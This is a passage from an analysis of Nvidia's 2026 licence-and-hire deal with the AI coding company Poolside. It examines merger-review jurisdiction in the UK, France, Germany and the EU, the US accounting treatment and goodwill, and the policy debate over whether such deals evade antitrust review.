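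Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in November 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger. It did not review the deal, because Inflection had not done enough business in Germany.

Poolside resembles Inflection in the ways that mattered most to these authorities. Nvidia has made offers to nearly the whole technical team and licensed the Model Factory, the system that team works with, so the engineers could continue their work at Nvidia. The case for calling the deal a merger is stronger than it was for Inflection in that the Model Factory is a means of producing new models, while Microsoft's licence was mainly for existing ones. It is weaker in that Poolside's leaders are staying and still have products to sell to their existing customers. However, the UK definition of an enterprise covers part of a business, so the CMA could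 treat the model-building team as an enterprise on its own.

### Whether the London and Paris offices matter

Poolside's London office could give the CMA jurisdiction. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a merger if one party has at least a third of the supply of some product in the UK and more than £350 million of UK revenue, and the other has some connection with the country. The two companies do not need to sell the same thing. Nvidia very probably meets the share and revenue thresholds through its data centre chips, and staff working in London would connect Poolside to the UK. The connection would be clearer if some of the 109 engineers work there.

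The CMA has four months to open an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal closes or when its main facts become public, whichever is later. The terms became public around 21 August 2026, so the period cannot end before about 21 December. The CMA would probably clear the deal on competition between models, for much the same reasons as with Inflection, so it would need a concern about Nvidia's chips to justify an in-depth investigation.

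A deal normally reaches the European Commission only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of annual revenue in the EU, and there is no sign that Poolside comes close. Some member states can call in smaller deals and refer them to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out GPUs among computing jobs, and the Commission approved the purchase that December. In 2025 the French competition authority was still asking for a similar power.

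The French competition authority can act against a completed purchase if a dominant company used it to strengthen its dominance. In November 2025 it fined Doctolib, a medical booking service, partly for buying its rival MonDocteur in 2018 in a deal too small to require reporting. That approach would be difficult to use against Nvidia, because Nvidia's dominance is in chips and Poolside makes AI models.

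Germany requires companies to report deals worth more than €400 million if the target does substantial business there. The price would be high enough, but Poolside would also need German customers or researchers, and neither is evident from its public statements. Offices in Paris or London do not count.

### How the accounts treat the deal

US accounting rules treat a deal as an acquisition if the buyer gains control of a business, which does not have to be a company. Accountants first check whether substantially all the value of what the buyer gets lies in a single asset or a group of similar assets. If it does, the deal counts as a purchase of assets rather than of a business. The rules don't set a percentage for "substantially all", but accountants commonly use about 90%.

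If the deal fails that screen, the accountants look for an input, such as technology, and a process that can turn it into something to sell. For a group with no sales yet, the process must include an organised workforce with the necessary skills.

Suppose Nvidia values everything it gets for the $6 billion at exactly that sum. The licence would then have to be worth about $5.4 billion to pass as a single asset, leaving

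$600 million ÷ 109 ≈ $5.5 million

for each engineer. If Nvidia thinks an experienced team that is ready to work is worth more than that, it has bought more than a licence. The second step is then easy, because the Model Factory is the input and the people who built it are the workforce. The answer could change if few of the 109 accepted.

Nvidia seems to have accounted for its Groq deal as a business combination. Its goodwill rose from about $6 billion in October 2025 to nearly $21 billion in January 2026, and no other deal it completed in those months was large enough to explain the increase. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that the buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets, and only a business combination creates it. In accounting terms, most of the $17 billion therefore went on something other than the licence, including the value of a trained team.

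Yet an Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company had acquired Groq and called it "a separate and independent business", according to the Miami Herald. That denial is compatible with the accounting, since Nvidia can take over a working business within Groq without owning Groq. The accounting does not decide the legal question, because the HSR Act has its own definition of an asset. But it is evidence against the idea that Nvidia simply licensed some technology and separately hired some people.

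Nvidia does not mention Poolside in its accounts for the quarter to July, so readers can only infer how it treats the deal. The accounting treatment affects later profits. If Nvidia records the whole $6 billion as a licence with a useful life of five years, it will charge $300 million against profit each quarter. If it records $1.5 billion as the licence and $4.5 billion as goodwill, the quarterly charge falls to $75 million, because US companies write down goodwill only if the business loses value.

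The $1 billion stake is accounted for separately. Investors with less than 20% of a company and no significant influence over it usually record the shares as an ordinary investment. But because Nvidia negotiated the shares and the licence together, its accountants should check that the price of each is realistic. If Poolside were worth only $6 billion before the investment, Nvidia's one-thirteenth stake would be worth about $540 million afterwards, and the other $460 million would actually be payment for the licence.

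### Do these deals evade review?

Warren and colleagues argue that licence-and-hire deals are "de facto mergers" in which the buyer gets the technology and the people, the startup stops being a serious competitor, and officials find out too late to do much about it. Warren and Blumenthal added that Nvidia's licence from Groq was non-exclusive on paper, but that the technology would lose value for everyone else because the people who could improve it had gone to Nvidia. That argument applies at least as well to Poolside's Model Factory.

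CCIA replies that the deals are lawful. It argues that neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires a filing, and that combining them doesn't change this. CCIA is right about the HSR Act, even when nearly all the builders leave, because the act doesn't limit hiring. CCIA also relies on a line in the Clayton Act that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Congress wrote that line to protect trade unions from antitrust suits, so it is a poor guide to whether a company can take over a business by hiring its staff. Showing that the present rules permit a deal also doesn't answer senators who complain that the rules miss it.

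Both sides cite the FTC's January 2025 report on AI partnerships. CCIA writes that the report found no systemic concerns about these deals, while Warren and colleagues quote its warning about locking in the dominance of large companies. The report mainly covers cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence for either side. CCIA also cites an FTC study of more than 600 unreported acquisitions, but that study covers 2010 to 2019, before deals like Nvidia's became common in AI.

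Speed is a real advantage. Nvidia closed the Groq deal months faster than it expects to close the Hugging Face purchase, and a leading coding model can become obsolete in those months. Engineers unsure where they will work may also leave during a long review. CCIA cites research that found inventors at high-technology startups were 20% more likely to leave after an acquisition, which is a reason to hire them directly. These points apply equally when the whole team moves. But much of the time saved comes from skipping the review, so the speed argument partly supports the senators' point.

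The claim that these deals preserve a competitor is much weaker for Poolside. The company can legally train new models, but it would first have to replace about a hundred specialists while Nvidia and the large labs are also hiring. Groq survived the loss of its leaders and raised money again. Scale AI, which prepares training data, fared worse after Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive in June 2025. According to Warren and colleagues, Google and many other customers left because they saw Scale as part of a competitor, and the company cut 200 jobs within weeks. The banks and defence contractors that buy from Poolside have less reason to fear Nvidia, but they may still doubt that Laguna will have a successor.

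A better defence is that Poolside could not have remained a strong competitor. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* summarises this argument, which the economist Richter made against the theory that buyers use such deals to eliminate future rivals. The argument fits Poolside well because the company had failed to raise $2 billion and lost its cluster before Nvidia made its offer. If the team was going to fall behind, the public lost little when it moved to Nemotron, where it may produce better open models.

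That defence still leaves out the possibility that Amazon, Google or another lab could have licensed the Model Factory and hired the engineers. Some of those buyers design chips that compete with Nvidia's. The failed funding round had also depended on Nvidia's money, and Nvidia made the chips Poolside could not afford. In a merger review, regulators would have examined these alternatives while the team was still together.

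CCIA objects that officials could not write a workable rule for these deals. Companies need to know in advance whether they must file, and a test such as whether a deal "functionally resembles" an acquisition would leave them unsure. This is a good objection to a vague rule, but a numerical rule seems possible. Officials could require a filing whenever a buyer pays a company more than the HSR threshold for a licence and offers jobs to more than half of its technical staff within a year. Buyers might stop just short of half, and Congress might have to amend the HSR Act first, since it covers only shares and assets. But Nvidia could have applied this test to the Poolside deal in advance, without predicting what would happen to the company.
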